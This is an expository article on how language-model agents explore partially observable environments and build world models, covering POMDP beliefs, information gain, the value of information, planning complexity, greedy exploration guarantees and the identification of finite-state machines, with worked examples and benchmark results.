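# How well language-model agents explore unknown environments and build world models from partial observations

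## What it means to build a world model from partial views

A world model is an account of an environment, held internally or written down, that lets an agent predict the effects of its actions and the parts of the environment it has not yet seen. People build such models all the time. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who cooks regularly in their own kitchen, who can tell from the steam how much longer a covered pot needs, notices when the knives have moved to another drawer, and can plan a set of dishes.

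An agent in an unfamiliar environment starts without a model of it. The agent receives partial observations, which leave some of the environment's true state hidden. It has to choose actions that yield informative views (active exploration), combine those views into one account, and judge when it knows enough. Roboticists and operations researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. Researchers now test software agents built on large language models on the same problem, in environments that may be a suite of rooms, a video game without instructions, or a patient's medical history.

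### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in a context, such as text or images, and returns an output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou et al., 2026) defines an agent as a system that combines one or more model calls with interaction with something outside the model. The agent receives a task, tracks its progress, observes the results of its actions, and decides whether to continue or stop. The simplest case is answering a single question, with one call and no external action. The model doesn't explore in this case, because whoever wrote the question has already chosen what it sees.

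The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four elements a harness needs during a task: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and controls such as limits and checks. Memory depends heavily on context management, because within a run the model can use only what the harness puts back into its context or lets it look up. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) separates external actions, which interact with the world, from internal ones, such as reading the agent's own memory. Opening a door can reveal something new about a building, while rereading notes may only lead the agent to a conclusion it had missed.

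An agent's score in an unfamiliar environment depends on both the model and its harness, and the choice of harness can decide the result. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an example from its benchmark of the same name, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness from outside researchers. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

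### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard mathematical description of acting when the true state is hidden is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Warrier and colleagues write it as a tuple of five parts, (S, A, O, T, Ω):

- S is the set of states the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- O is the set of observations the agent can receive.
- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
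- Ω is the observation function. Ω(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier states or actions. This five-part version has no reward, which suits reward-free exploration, where the agent can investigate before anyone sets a goal or a score. The classic treatment, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), adds a reward function that scores each action in each state.

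Their opening example is a robot in a large office building, where many corridors look alike. A robot that reacts only to its latest view will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it needs memory. The POMDP framework represents this memory as a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state given everything the agent has observed. A correctly computed belief contains everything the past can contribute to knowing the present state, so the robot could discard its log. Keeping only the most likely state would not be enough, because the robot's best action can depend on how uncertain it is. If it can't tell whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh, it should probably stop to read a sign, which would be unnecessary if it were sure of its floor.

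After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = Ω(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each resulting state, based on the old belief and the effects of the action. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the agent's observation would be in that state. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to one.

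Suppose a set of keys is in one of four rooms, each equally likely, and the agent looks in the kitchen and sees no keys. The keys do not move, so the sum leaves the belief at 1/4 per room. The probability of seeing no keys in the kitchen is 0 if they are there and 1 if they are in any other room, so the overall probability of seeing no keys there is 3/4. Dividing by this gives 0 for the kitchen and (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3 for each of the other rooms. Now suppose the agent misses the keys one time in five when they are in the room it checks. If it sees no keys in the kitchen, the probability that they are there is 1/16, and the probability for each other room is 5/16.

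Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which actions also change the state. A robot is somewhere in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, staying put if the row ends in that direction. It starts with a belief of 1/3 on each non-goal square. After one step east without seeing the goal, its beliefs for the four squares, from west to east, are 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second such step, they are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it is in the fourth square, although none of its observations distinguished that square from the first or second.

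Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. It is the sum, over all states, of b(s) × log₂(1/b(s)), measured in bits, and it is highest when all states are equally likely. When the keys are equally likely to be in any of four rooms, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent looks in the kitchen and the keys aren't there, three rooms remain and the entropy falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, so the information gain is about 0.415 bits. Finding the keys there would gain the full 2 bits. The expected gain from looking in the kitchen is therefore 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits. A question that split the rooms two against two would gain exactly 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no answer can yield on average.

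The difference grows with the size of the search. The information theory course notes *ORIE 4742* describe two guessing games, each with 64 possibilities. In one, the player looks for a number from 0 to 63 and can halve the range with every question, so six questions suffice. In the other, the player looks for a submarine on an eight-by-eight grid, and the first shot at a single square yields only about 0.12 bits on average. How fast an agent can learn therefore depends on both the available actions and its skill in choosing among them. Finding the best sequence of looks is also much harder to compute than the score of a single look.

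A single observation can also raise entropy. If an agent assigns 97% to the kitchen and 1% to each of the three other rooms, its entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it then finds the kitchen empty, its entropy rises to 1.585 bits, which is correct because its earlier confidence was misplaced. Averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns them, an observation never raises entropy.

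These quantities require a list of probabilities, which a language model does not usually keep. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the belief mainly as an analytical abstraction of what the agent has understood. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its belief at each step by writing out a cognitive map, a layout of objects and their positions. It also measures exploration without relying on what the model writes. For each object, it takes the logarithm of the number of positions still consistent with the agent's observations, then reports the share of the initial uncertainty that has been removed. By that measure, the agent that has found the kitchen empty has removed about 21% of its initial uncertainty.

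### State, rules and goal

In the four-room search, only the location of the keys is unknown. The agent knows what looking does and what it is looking for. Kaelbling and colleagues likewise assume throughout that the agent has a complete and correct account of how the world works and what earns reward, and lacks only the current state. Agents in unfamiliar environments may also not know the rules (what their actions do) or the goal (what counts as success). Once an agent knows the state, the rules and the goal, the remaining problem is planning with full information.

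Existing tests withhold different combinations of the environment's state, its rules and the agent's goal. In Zhang and colleagues' rooms, the agent knows its actions, the number of rooms and the names of the objects, but must find out where the objects are and which way they face. In one of Zou and colleagues' tasks, the agent must work out a diagnosis by questioning a simulated patient. Warrier and colleagues withhold the rules of small grid worlds and let the agent experiment without reward. The agent knows what type of test will follow but learns the specific target only when the test begins. ARC-AGI-3 leaves the player to discover all three, as Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) emphasise in *Tycho*, which describes their agent for those games.

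| Setting | Current state | Rules | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office robot (Kaelbling and colleagues) | Hidden | Known | Known |
| Rooms with objects (Zhang and colleagues) | Hidden | Known | Known: build an accurate map |
| Patient interview (Zou and colleagues) | Hidden | Known | Known |
| Grid worlds (Warrier and colleagues) | Partly hidden | Hidden | Specific target given at the test |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | Partly hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

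A low score in the bottom row could come from any of the three columns. One way to narrow down the cause is to run the same game with and without the rules supplied, as *DiG-bench* (2026) does with a set of text-based games. The gap between the two runs estimates how much having to discover the rules lowers the score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to beat one of the games even when given the true rules, so not knowing the rules cannot be the only reason it fails that game.

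In principle, a POMDP can handle unknown rules by treating them as a part of the state that never changes, so that the belief also assigns probabilities to possible sets of rules. In practice, there are far too many possible sets to list. Lehmann and colleagues assign no probabilities to them. Their agent works from one hypothesis that fits the record so far, can note rival hypotheses, and may take an action to tell them apart.

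### Where an agent can go wrong

Even with one unknown, an agent can fail at several steps. It may choose its observations badly, for example by returning to the kitchen it has just searched. It may look in the right room but misperceive what is there, overlooking the keys or misjudging which way a chair faces. It may also fail to integrate its views. Each view is relative to the agent's position and heading, so the agent has to translate "to my left" into "against the north wall" before it can combine that view with what it saw from another doorway. If it has lost track of its heading, it will put a correctly seen object in the wrong place.

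Remembering is separate from integrating. An agent may record the study correctly and, five moves later, write out a map in which the study has changed. Zhang and colleagues score this as stability, checking at each later step whether the agent's stated position for an object it has already seen has become less accurate. Revising is nearly the opposite, because the agent should change its old record. Zhang and colleagues use the term belief inertia for cases where, for example, the agent sees that somebody has moved the keys but its map still shows them in the old place.

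The agent must also decide when to stop exploring, since it can leave rooms unsearched by stopping too early or waste actions on facts it could already infer. Finally, it must plan, and it may fail to find a route even with a perfect map.

A final score combines the effects of all seven steps, so researchers hold some steps fixed to separate them. Zou and colleagues divide the steps coarsely into action selection, which determines what evidence arrives, and belief tracking, which determines what the agent concludes from it. They replay the same sequence of actions and let a stronger method update the beliefs. Zhang and colleagues similarly give a model the observations that a scripted explorer collected. The active-passive gap is the model's score in this passive setting minus its score when it explores for itself. The gap reflects both the choice of observations and the decision to stop,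 so it cannot by itself show which of the two went wrong.

### Where the model resides, and when it is complete

Researchers use "world model" for models stored in different places, including the network's weights, the numbers set by training. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently diverse set of goals, with a bounded shortfall from the best possible performance, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also gives a procedure for recovering an approximate transition function from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random, although randomness makes the recovered model less accurate. Both results concern agents that are already competent in the environment.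 An agent entering an unfamiliar house may expect kitchens to have cupboards because of its training, but its weights don't contain the layout of that house.

The agent has to store that layout somewhere during the visit. It can keep it in the context, as a transcript of observations or a map it has written, but the layout is lost if the harness clears the context without saving it. The agent can also write the layout to a file. In the system that Lehmann and colleagues built, the harness clears the conversation after every level of a game, while notes and programs remain on disk. The central file is an executable world model, a program whose four required functions set up the starting state from the first picture, apply an action, draw the resulting picture, and decide whether the level is won, lost or still going. The agent can run this program against past observations to find errors and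 use it to search for plans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a language model simulating the world itself and building a simulation to run later.

According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the parts of a real agent's world model are usually scattered across prompts, weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update.

"Complete" has several meanings too. The most demanding is a correct account of every state the environment could be in, including unreachable ones. No explorer could check such an account, so a more reasonable standard covers every reachable state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) gives a strict definition of this sort for models that generate sequences. It treats the true world as a finite-state machine that allows some sequences of moves and forbids others. A model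 recovers that world if it gives positive probability to every allowed sequence and to no forbidden one.

In the third sense, which is the most useful for testing agents, a world model is complete if it correctly answers every question of a stated kind about the environment, including questions about parts the agent did not visit. Warrier and colleagues formalise such questions as environment-level queries, which are functions that take the whole environment and return an answer, such as whether one state is reachable from another. An agent can have a complete model in this sense without seeing everything. If it knows the keys are in one of four rooms and has found three of them empty, it can answer "where are the keys?" without opening the last door. Whether exploration can settle every question of a given kind depends on the environment, because some environments include moves that the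 agent cannot undo.

A game that Lehmann and colleagues analyse shows how much the choice of question matters. The player has a hidden budget of moves, and a bar of 64 cells shows the share of moves left, rounded to the nearest cell. After one move the bar shows 63 cells, which fits any budget from 43 to 127. After two it shows 61, which leaves only 43 to 51 (the true budget is 50). All nine of these budgets would give a bar of 60 cells after the third move. An agent that settled on any of them would therefore predict the next bar correctly, but for eight of the nine it would be wrong about when the moves run out.

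## Why choosing what to observe is harder than planning with a known map

An agent that knows the state, the rules and the goal can work out its whole plan before it moves, but an agent that is still exploring can't, because its best next action depends on what it will see along the way. It needs extra computation to plan for many possible observations, and extra actions to make those observations. A faster computer shortens the planning time but doesn't reduce the number of actions needed.

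### Plans that branch

Suppose an agent has three possible actions and must plan four steps. If it knows the starting state and every action has one certain outcome, a plan is a list of four actions, and there are 3⁴ = 81 possible plans. If the state is hidden and each action produces one of two observations, the plan must specify what to do after each observation. Kaelbling and colleagues draw such a plan as a policy tree, with the first action at the top, a branch for each observation, and another action at the end of each branch. A four-step tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 places for an action, so there are 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 possible trees.

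The number of trees grows so quickly because each tree consists of a first action and, for each of the two observations, a shorter tree to follow. With three possible actions, N shorter trees produce 3 × N² trees that are one step longer. This gives 3, 27, 2,187 and 14,348,907 trees for one to four steps. A fifth step raises the number of action lists from 81 to 243, and the number of trees to about 618 trillion.

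Neither kind of planner has to try every candidate. In a known world, dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and stores the best achievable value for each state, so the work grows only with the number of states, actions and steps. The same method works when the state is hidden, but it then needs a value for every belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues handle this by keeping only the trees that are best for at least one belief. In their best-known example, with three actions and two observations, only five of the 27 two-step trees remain. In other problems, though, even writing down an optimal policy can take exponential space, because the right action depends on everything the agent has done and seen. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) describe this "curse of history" in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*.

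In a passive setting, someone else has already chosen the observations, so the agent avoids this branching. This is one reason to expect a gap between active and passive performance.

### What the complexity results say

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE, which includes P and NP, contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

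Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy is P-complete when the agent always sees the state. Efficient algorithms therefore exist, although running them on many processors probably wouldn't make them much faster. With partial observation and a finite number of steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which makes an efficient algorithm even less likely than for NP-complete problems. Even with unlimited computation beforehand, an agent most likely cannot follow an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory during the run.

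Choosing what to observe is hard because actions alternate with observations. The agent needs a first action that, averaged over the possible observations, leaves it with a good second action, and so on. Two-player games of limited length have the same structure, with the opponent's replies in place of the observations. A computer can evaluate one branch at a time and reuse its memory, so polynomial memory is enough, but it has exponentially many branches to work through.

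If the agent receives no observations, its plan is again a plain list of actions, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that the planning problem drops to NP-complete. A blind agent therefore has an easier planning problem, but it can never do better than an agent that receives observations, since that agent could ignore them.

Accepting a less-than-optimal policy does not remove the difficulty in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, efficient algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that considering only policies with a short description lowers the complexity to NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Checking such a policy can still require adding up the probabilities of exponentially many outcomes.

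When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. Rote (2024) shows in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* that the problem is undecidable even for a single machine with seven states and fixed, known rules, where only the starting belief varies. No algorithm can decide, for every starting belief, whether some sequence of actions reaches the machine's target state with a probability above 1/7.

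Madani and colleagues extend their result to problems with discounting, where later rewards count for progressively less. The result matters less in practice for these problems because, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, a planner can approximate the value of a discounted problem to any desired accuracy by looking far enough ahead. It can't always determine, however, whether the exact value is just above or just below a threshold.

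### The tiger problem and the value of information

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between looking and acting with the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. The agent can also listen, which takes away 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time.

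An agent that opens a door at random can expect (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. If it listens once and opens the door away from the sound, it can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still a loss. If it listens twice and hears the tiger on the same side both times, it has located the tiger with probability 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the other door is worth about +6.7. If the two sounds disagree, the agent is back at 50%.

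| What the agent knows | Probability of opening the safe door | Expected value of opening, before listening costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | −45 |
| One listen | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two agreeing listens | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| Three agreeing listens | 0.995 | +9.4 |
| The tiger's position | 1 | +10 |

With full information, the agent can solve the problem in one action. Without it, the agent has to decide how much certainty is worth the penalty for listening. Suppose the task ends after the agent opens one door. If the agent listens until it has heard one side two more times than the other, it needs about 2.7 listens on average, and its average reward after the listening penalty is about 4.0. Waiting for a lead of three raises that reward to about 5.2, while waiting for a lead of four lowers it to 4.2. The best listening strategy therefore yields about half the reward available with full information.

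In Kaelbling and colleagues' own version, the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one, and the game continues with later rewards discounted. Listening also delays the next reward, so the best policy opens a door as soon as the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. When listening is 65% accurate instead of 85%, the required difference rises to five.

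The value of information is the expected value of acting optimally after an observation, minus the expected value of acting optimally without it. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that this difference is never negative if the cost of the observation is excluded. An observation is worth making if its value exceeds its cost. Information gain is different, because an observation can remove a lot of uncertainty about something that doesn't affect what the agent should do.

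An agent that values observations one at a time can reject observations that would be worthwhile together. Suppose the agent in front of the doors can also leave for a reward of 0. Without listening, its best choice is to leave. This is still true after one listen, when opening a door has an expected reward of −6.5. The first listen therefore has no value by itself, and an agent that considers only the next observation would not give up 1 unit of reward for it. Two listens agree with probability 0.745, in which case the agent gains about 6.7 on average, so together they are worth about 5.0 and reduce the reward by only 2. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes the same failure in diagnostic software, which may stop testing because no single test is worth its cost, even though a pair of tests would be. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes ranking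 the tests by their individual value and then evaluating the best two together, the best three, and so on.

Some planners ignore the value of information because they use a common shortcut, which is to compute the value of each action as if the state will become known after the next step. Such a planner has no reason to give up reward for an observation. If the agent at the doors can also "wait" with no penalty, the planner will wait forever, because waiting appears to lead to a certain 10 and listening to only 9. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* proves that such planners fall short of the optimum whenever a purely informative action would gain more reward than it gives up.

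Planners that do account for information must search far enough ahead to find its benefit. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that many steps may separate an observation from the reward it makes possible. A planner with unlimited time would find the connection, but one with little time may find only the penalty for observing.

### Roads that may be blocked

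Finding the shortest route through a known road network is easy, and ordinary navigation software does it in a fraction of a second. In the Canadian traveller problem, some roads may be impassable, and the traveller learns whether a road is open only on reaching one end of it. *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (2012) analyses a version in which the traveller has the map and knows the probability that each road is blocked. The paper shows that minimising the expected distance is still PSPACE-complete. Even finding the best first move is PSPACE-hard, so the problem is not hard only because a full policy can be exponentially long.

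Suppose the traveller has two routes to town. One is 10 km long but crosses a bridge, 2 km from the start, that may be closed. The other is 15 km long and always open. If the traveller heads for the bridge and finds it closed, the trip is 2 km out, 2 km back and 15 km on the long route, or 19 km in all. When the chance of closure is 30%, trying the bridge takes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 19 = 12.7 km on average, which is shorter than the long route. The long route is shorter on average when the chance of closure is above about 56%.

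A traveller who knew the bridge's condition before leaving would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5 km. A phone call to ask about the bridge is therefore worth up to 1.2 km of driving. Such calls shorten the trip but complicate the planning, because the traveller must also decide which roads to ask about. *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* shows that with such remote sensing the problem is NP-hard even on maps where the routes from start to destination share no roads.

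Other researchers drop the probabilities and study the worst case. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (2026) studies a version in which at most k roads are blocked, and considers the ratio of the traveller's distance to the length of the shortest open route. This ratio can be large even on a simple map, such as one where k + 1 separate roads, each 1 km long, lead to the destination and every blockage is just before the end. An unlucky traveller drives down k blocked roads and back before finding the open one, covering 2k + 1 km. With three blocked roads, that is seven times the distance needed by someone who knows which road is open.

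### When the rules are unknown too

The tiger problem and the Canadian traveller problem both assume that the agent knows how its actions work, which may not be true in an unfamiliar environment. A Bayes-adaptive agent plans with a belief that covers the possible rules as well as the possible states. Lehmann and colleagues note that an action can then be useful because it improves the agent's position or because it improves the model the agent will use for later decisions.

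An agent faces a machine with two buttons. The left button always gives 5 points. The right button gives either 8 points every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. The right button gives 4 points on average, so an agent with one press left should choose the left button. With two presses left, it should try the right button first. That press gives 4 points on average. The second press gives 8 if the right button turned out to be good and 5 (from the left button) if it didn't, which averages 6.5. The expected total is 10.5 points, compared with 10 for pressing the left button twice. With 20 presses, trying the right button first gives 127.5 points on average, compared with 100 for pressing only the left button. An agent that plans with its average estimate of the rules, and doesn't consider what it might learn, will never press the right button.

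Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is rarely feasible. A small world with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs. If each pair always leads to the same next state, which could be any of the 10, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sets of rules, and the agent must still evaluate plans. Practical agents have to ignore almost all of these possibilities or rely on assumptions that exclude most of them.

Even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to experiment in an unknown environment. The standard worst case is a combination lock. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a wrong attempt rules out only one of them. Someone who knows the combination can open the lock on the first attempt, but someone who doesn't will need about 5,000 attempts on average, and no strategy can reduce that average if all combinations are equally likely. The first attempt yields, on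 average, about 0.0015 of the 13.3 bits needed to identify the combination.

Now suppose that each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. The explorer can solve the dials one at a time, trying 22 digits on average and 40 at most. The lock has as many combinations as before, but the clicks reveal partial progress. The same contrast appears in the theory of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. If the agent can see which state it is in, the number of attempts it needs to learn a good policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If states are hidden, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the task, because in the worst case the observations provide no useful information until the whole sequence is right. Lock-like machines also serve as hard cases in the theory of learning automata from queries.

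### When looking one step ahead is good enough

The simplest way to explore is greedily, by choosing whichever observation looks most useful now. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) proves that this is close to optimal under certain conditions. In the paper's setting, an agent selects from a finite set of items, such as places to search or tests to run. Each item has a hidden state, and the agent knows the probabilities of the possible states. It sees the state of each item it selects before selecting the next. Selecting an item must not change any item's state.

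A function f measures how much the agent has achieved, for example how many wrong hypotheses it has eliminated. Let ψ stand for the observations so far, and let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected increase in f from selecting item e next. The guarantee requires two properties:

- Adaptive monotonicity: Δ(e | ψ) ≥ 0 for every item e and every possible set of observations ψ. Selecting another item never hurts on average.
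- Adaptive submodularity: Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ, and e is not yet among the items selected. An item never becomes more useful because the agent has learned something else first.

If both conditions hold, a greedy agent that selects k items achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%, where e ≈ 2.718) of what the best possible policy achieves with k items. If the greedy agent may select twice as many items as the best policy, the figure rises to about 86%. Feige (1998) proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e with k items in general, even when the agent knows every item's state in advance.

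A related problem is to reach a target level Q of f with as few selections as possible. Golovin and Krause originally claimed that the greedy policy needs at most 1 + ln Q times as many selections as the best policy. According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), researchers have since proved a bound of 4 × (1 + ln Q).

The conditions hold when the task is to identify one hypothesis among many by asking questions with reliable answers, and f is the total probability of the hypotheses ruled out so far. Greedy selection then amounts to a generalised binary search, which picks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. Golovin and Krause use a version of this problem to show how much it helps to choose each question based on earlier answers. If 1,000 sensors in a row read −1 up to some unknown point and +1 after it, binary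 search finds the point with at most 10 readings. By their argument, any order of readings fixed in advance needs at least 125 on average.

The second property fails when observations are useful only in combination. Suppose the keys are in one of eight places in a dark room. The agent can feel around in one place at a time, or it can switch on the light and then look. It already knows that the switch works, so switching on the light yields no information by itself. Feeling in one place yields about 0.54 bits on average, so a greedy agent starts by feeling around. It needs 4.4 actions on average to locate the keys, while switching on the light and looking takes two actions. With 64 places, the greedy agent needs about 32 actions on average, and the better plan still takes two.

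A look provides 0 bits of information in the dark and 3 bits with the light on, an increase that violates adaptive submodularity. Flipping the switch also changes the state of the room, and Golovin and Krause say that their framework does not directly cover such actions. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) uses separate notation for how an action changes the world and what it reports. Its "paint" action changes an object without reporting anything, while its "inspect" action only reports on the object. A planner that uses such descriptions can represent how one action prepares for another, but it still has to find the right sequence.

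Greedy selection can fail even if nothing in the environment changes. Suppose two lamps are each on or off at random, and the keys are in the study if the lamps match and in the kitchen if they don't. Checking one lamp yields 0 bits about the keys, but checking both yields 1 bit. An agent that looks two steps ahead would handle this case and the dark room. But no fixed depth is always enough, because the switch might need a fuse, which might be in a locked cupboard. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunting" problems in which groups of items jointly encode a location. They prove that no efficient algorithm comes close to the best policy on all such problems, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

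### Hard puzzles with full information, and easy exploration

Planning can be hard even with a known map. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, everything is visible and each move has only one possible outcome. Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is still PSPACE-complete, as is finite-horizon planning with partial observation.

This is consistent with the result that fully observed planning is in P, because the two results measure problem size differently. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis assume a description that lists every state. A drawing of a Sokoban level is much shorter than such a list. A level with 50 free squares, 10 boxes and one player has about 411 billion arrangements, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is of little use. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* makes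 the general point that either incomplete information or a very compact description alone can make optimal planning intractable.

The claim that exploring is harder than planning therefore holds only when the rest of the problem stays the same. Full observation is a special case of partial observation in which each observation identifies the state, so the general problem with partial observation can't be easier. But searching four rooms for keys is much easier than solving a large Sokoban level. A low score on a test that combines exploration with difficult puzzles may be weak evidence of poor exploration.

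The complexity results also describe worst cases. Golowich and colleagues found that in the problems behind Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's simpler hardness proof, which establishes NP-hardness, the agent receives no information about the state. They therefore studied environments where every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, γ-observability, requires that whenever two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the probabilities they imply for the next observation differ by at least γ times that amount. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of 1/2.

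Under this condition, a mistake in the agent's initial belief fades exponentially fast as observations arrive, so the agent can act near-optimally while remembering only the recent past. The resulting algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) applies the same assumption to learning, where the agent doesn't know the rules in advance.

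The condition fits a robot with a noisy position sensor better than it fits an agent exploring a house. It requires at least as many possible observations as states, and it fails whenever two states look the same to the agent. An agent in the kitchen gets the same view whether the keys are in the study or the bedroom, so γ is 0. Active exploration matters most in environments like this, which the positive result does not cover.

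Prior knowledge can make even a combination lock manageable. Suppose the explorer thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner used one of 20 memorable dates. Trying those first gives a better than even chance of opening the lock within 13 attempts, compared with about 5,000 for an explorer without this knowledge. If the guess about the owner is wrong, the explorer has wasted only 20 attempts. An explorer who gave every other combination a probability of zero would have no reason to try any of them.

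Golovin and Krause's guarantee allows for imperfect priors in a similar way. If errors in the prior make the agent misjudge the benefit of an item by up to a factor of α overall, the guaranteed fraction falls from 1 − 1/e to 1 − e^(−1/α), which is about 39% when α is 2. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent assigns zero probability to something that can happen.

Language models bring a lot of prior knowledge to an unfamiliar environment, including how doors, keys and video games usually work. Lehmann and colleagues report a 2026 run in which their system, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the combined human baselines. It averaged about 36 actions per level, including exploration, in games with no stated rules or goals. Blind search through sequences of that length would be hopeless, so the agent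 must have been ruling out most possibilities without testing them. The run does not show how much of this came from the model's prior knowledge and how much from informative feedback in the games or from the harness, which let the agent test its ideas in a simulation before taking a real action.

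## When a hidden environment can be fully identified, and how agents do on hidden automata

Exploration can fully identify some environments, but in others it can never settle every question. The theory of what exploration can identify is most precise for machines with a finite number of states, which mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. Researchers have recently asked language models to identify such machines by experiment.

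### What no experiment can tell apart

Suppose an agent has a sealed box with two buttons, a and b, and a lamp. The lamp is off at first, then turns on and stays on once the agent presses b. One box might contain only a switch. Another might also contain a counter, not connected to the lamp, that records whether the number of presses of a is even or odd. No sequence of presses can show which box the agent has.

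The mathematician Edward Moore analysed this situation in 1956. He called two states of a machine indistinguishable if every experiment has the same outcome from either one. An agent can't separate such states, so its world model can be complete only up to behavioural equivalence. Such a model correctly predicts what the agent will observe after any sequence of actions, but its internal structure may differ from the environment's. This limit doesn't matter to an agent that only needs to predict its observations.

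Moore also proved a more serious limit: no finite experiment can identify a machine from among all possible machines. If the agent presses button b once and then button a 1,000 times, and the lamp stays on, the lamp might still go out on the next press. The agent therefore needs a prior assumption, such as an upper limit on the number of states. If two machines with at most n states each behave differently, they differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 2 presses, so with that limit a finite number of tests is enough.

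Experiments can also destroy evidence of the state a machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes Moore's example of a machine in which experiments can distinguish any two states, yet no single experiment can determine the starting state. The machine has four states and shows 1 in state 4 and 0 in the others. If the agent presses a first, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and no later output can show which one the machine started in. If it presses b first, the same happens with states 1 and 2, which both lead to state 3. The agent can still determine the final state. Moore proved that n(n − 1)/2 presses are enough to do this if the agent knows the rules of an n-state machine and any two of its states can be distinguished. For this machine, that is six presses.

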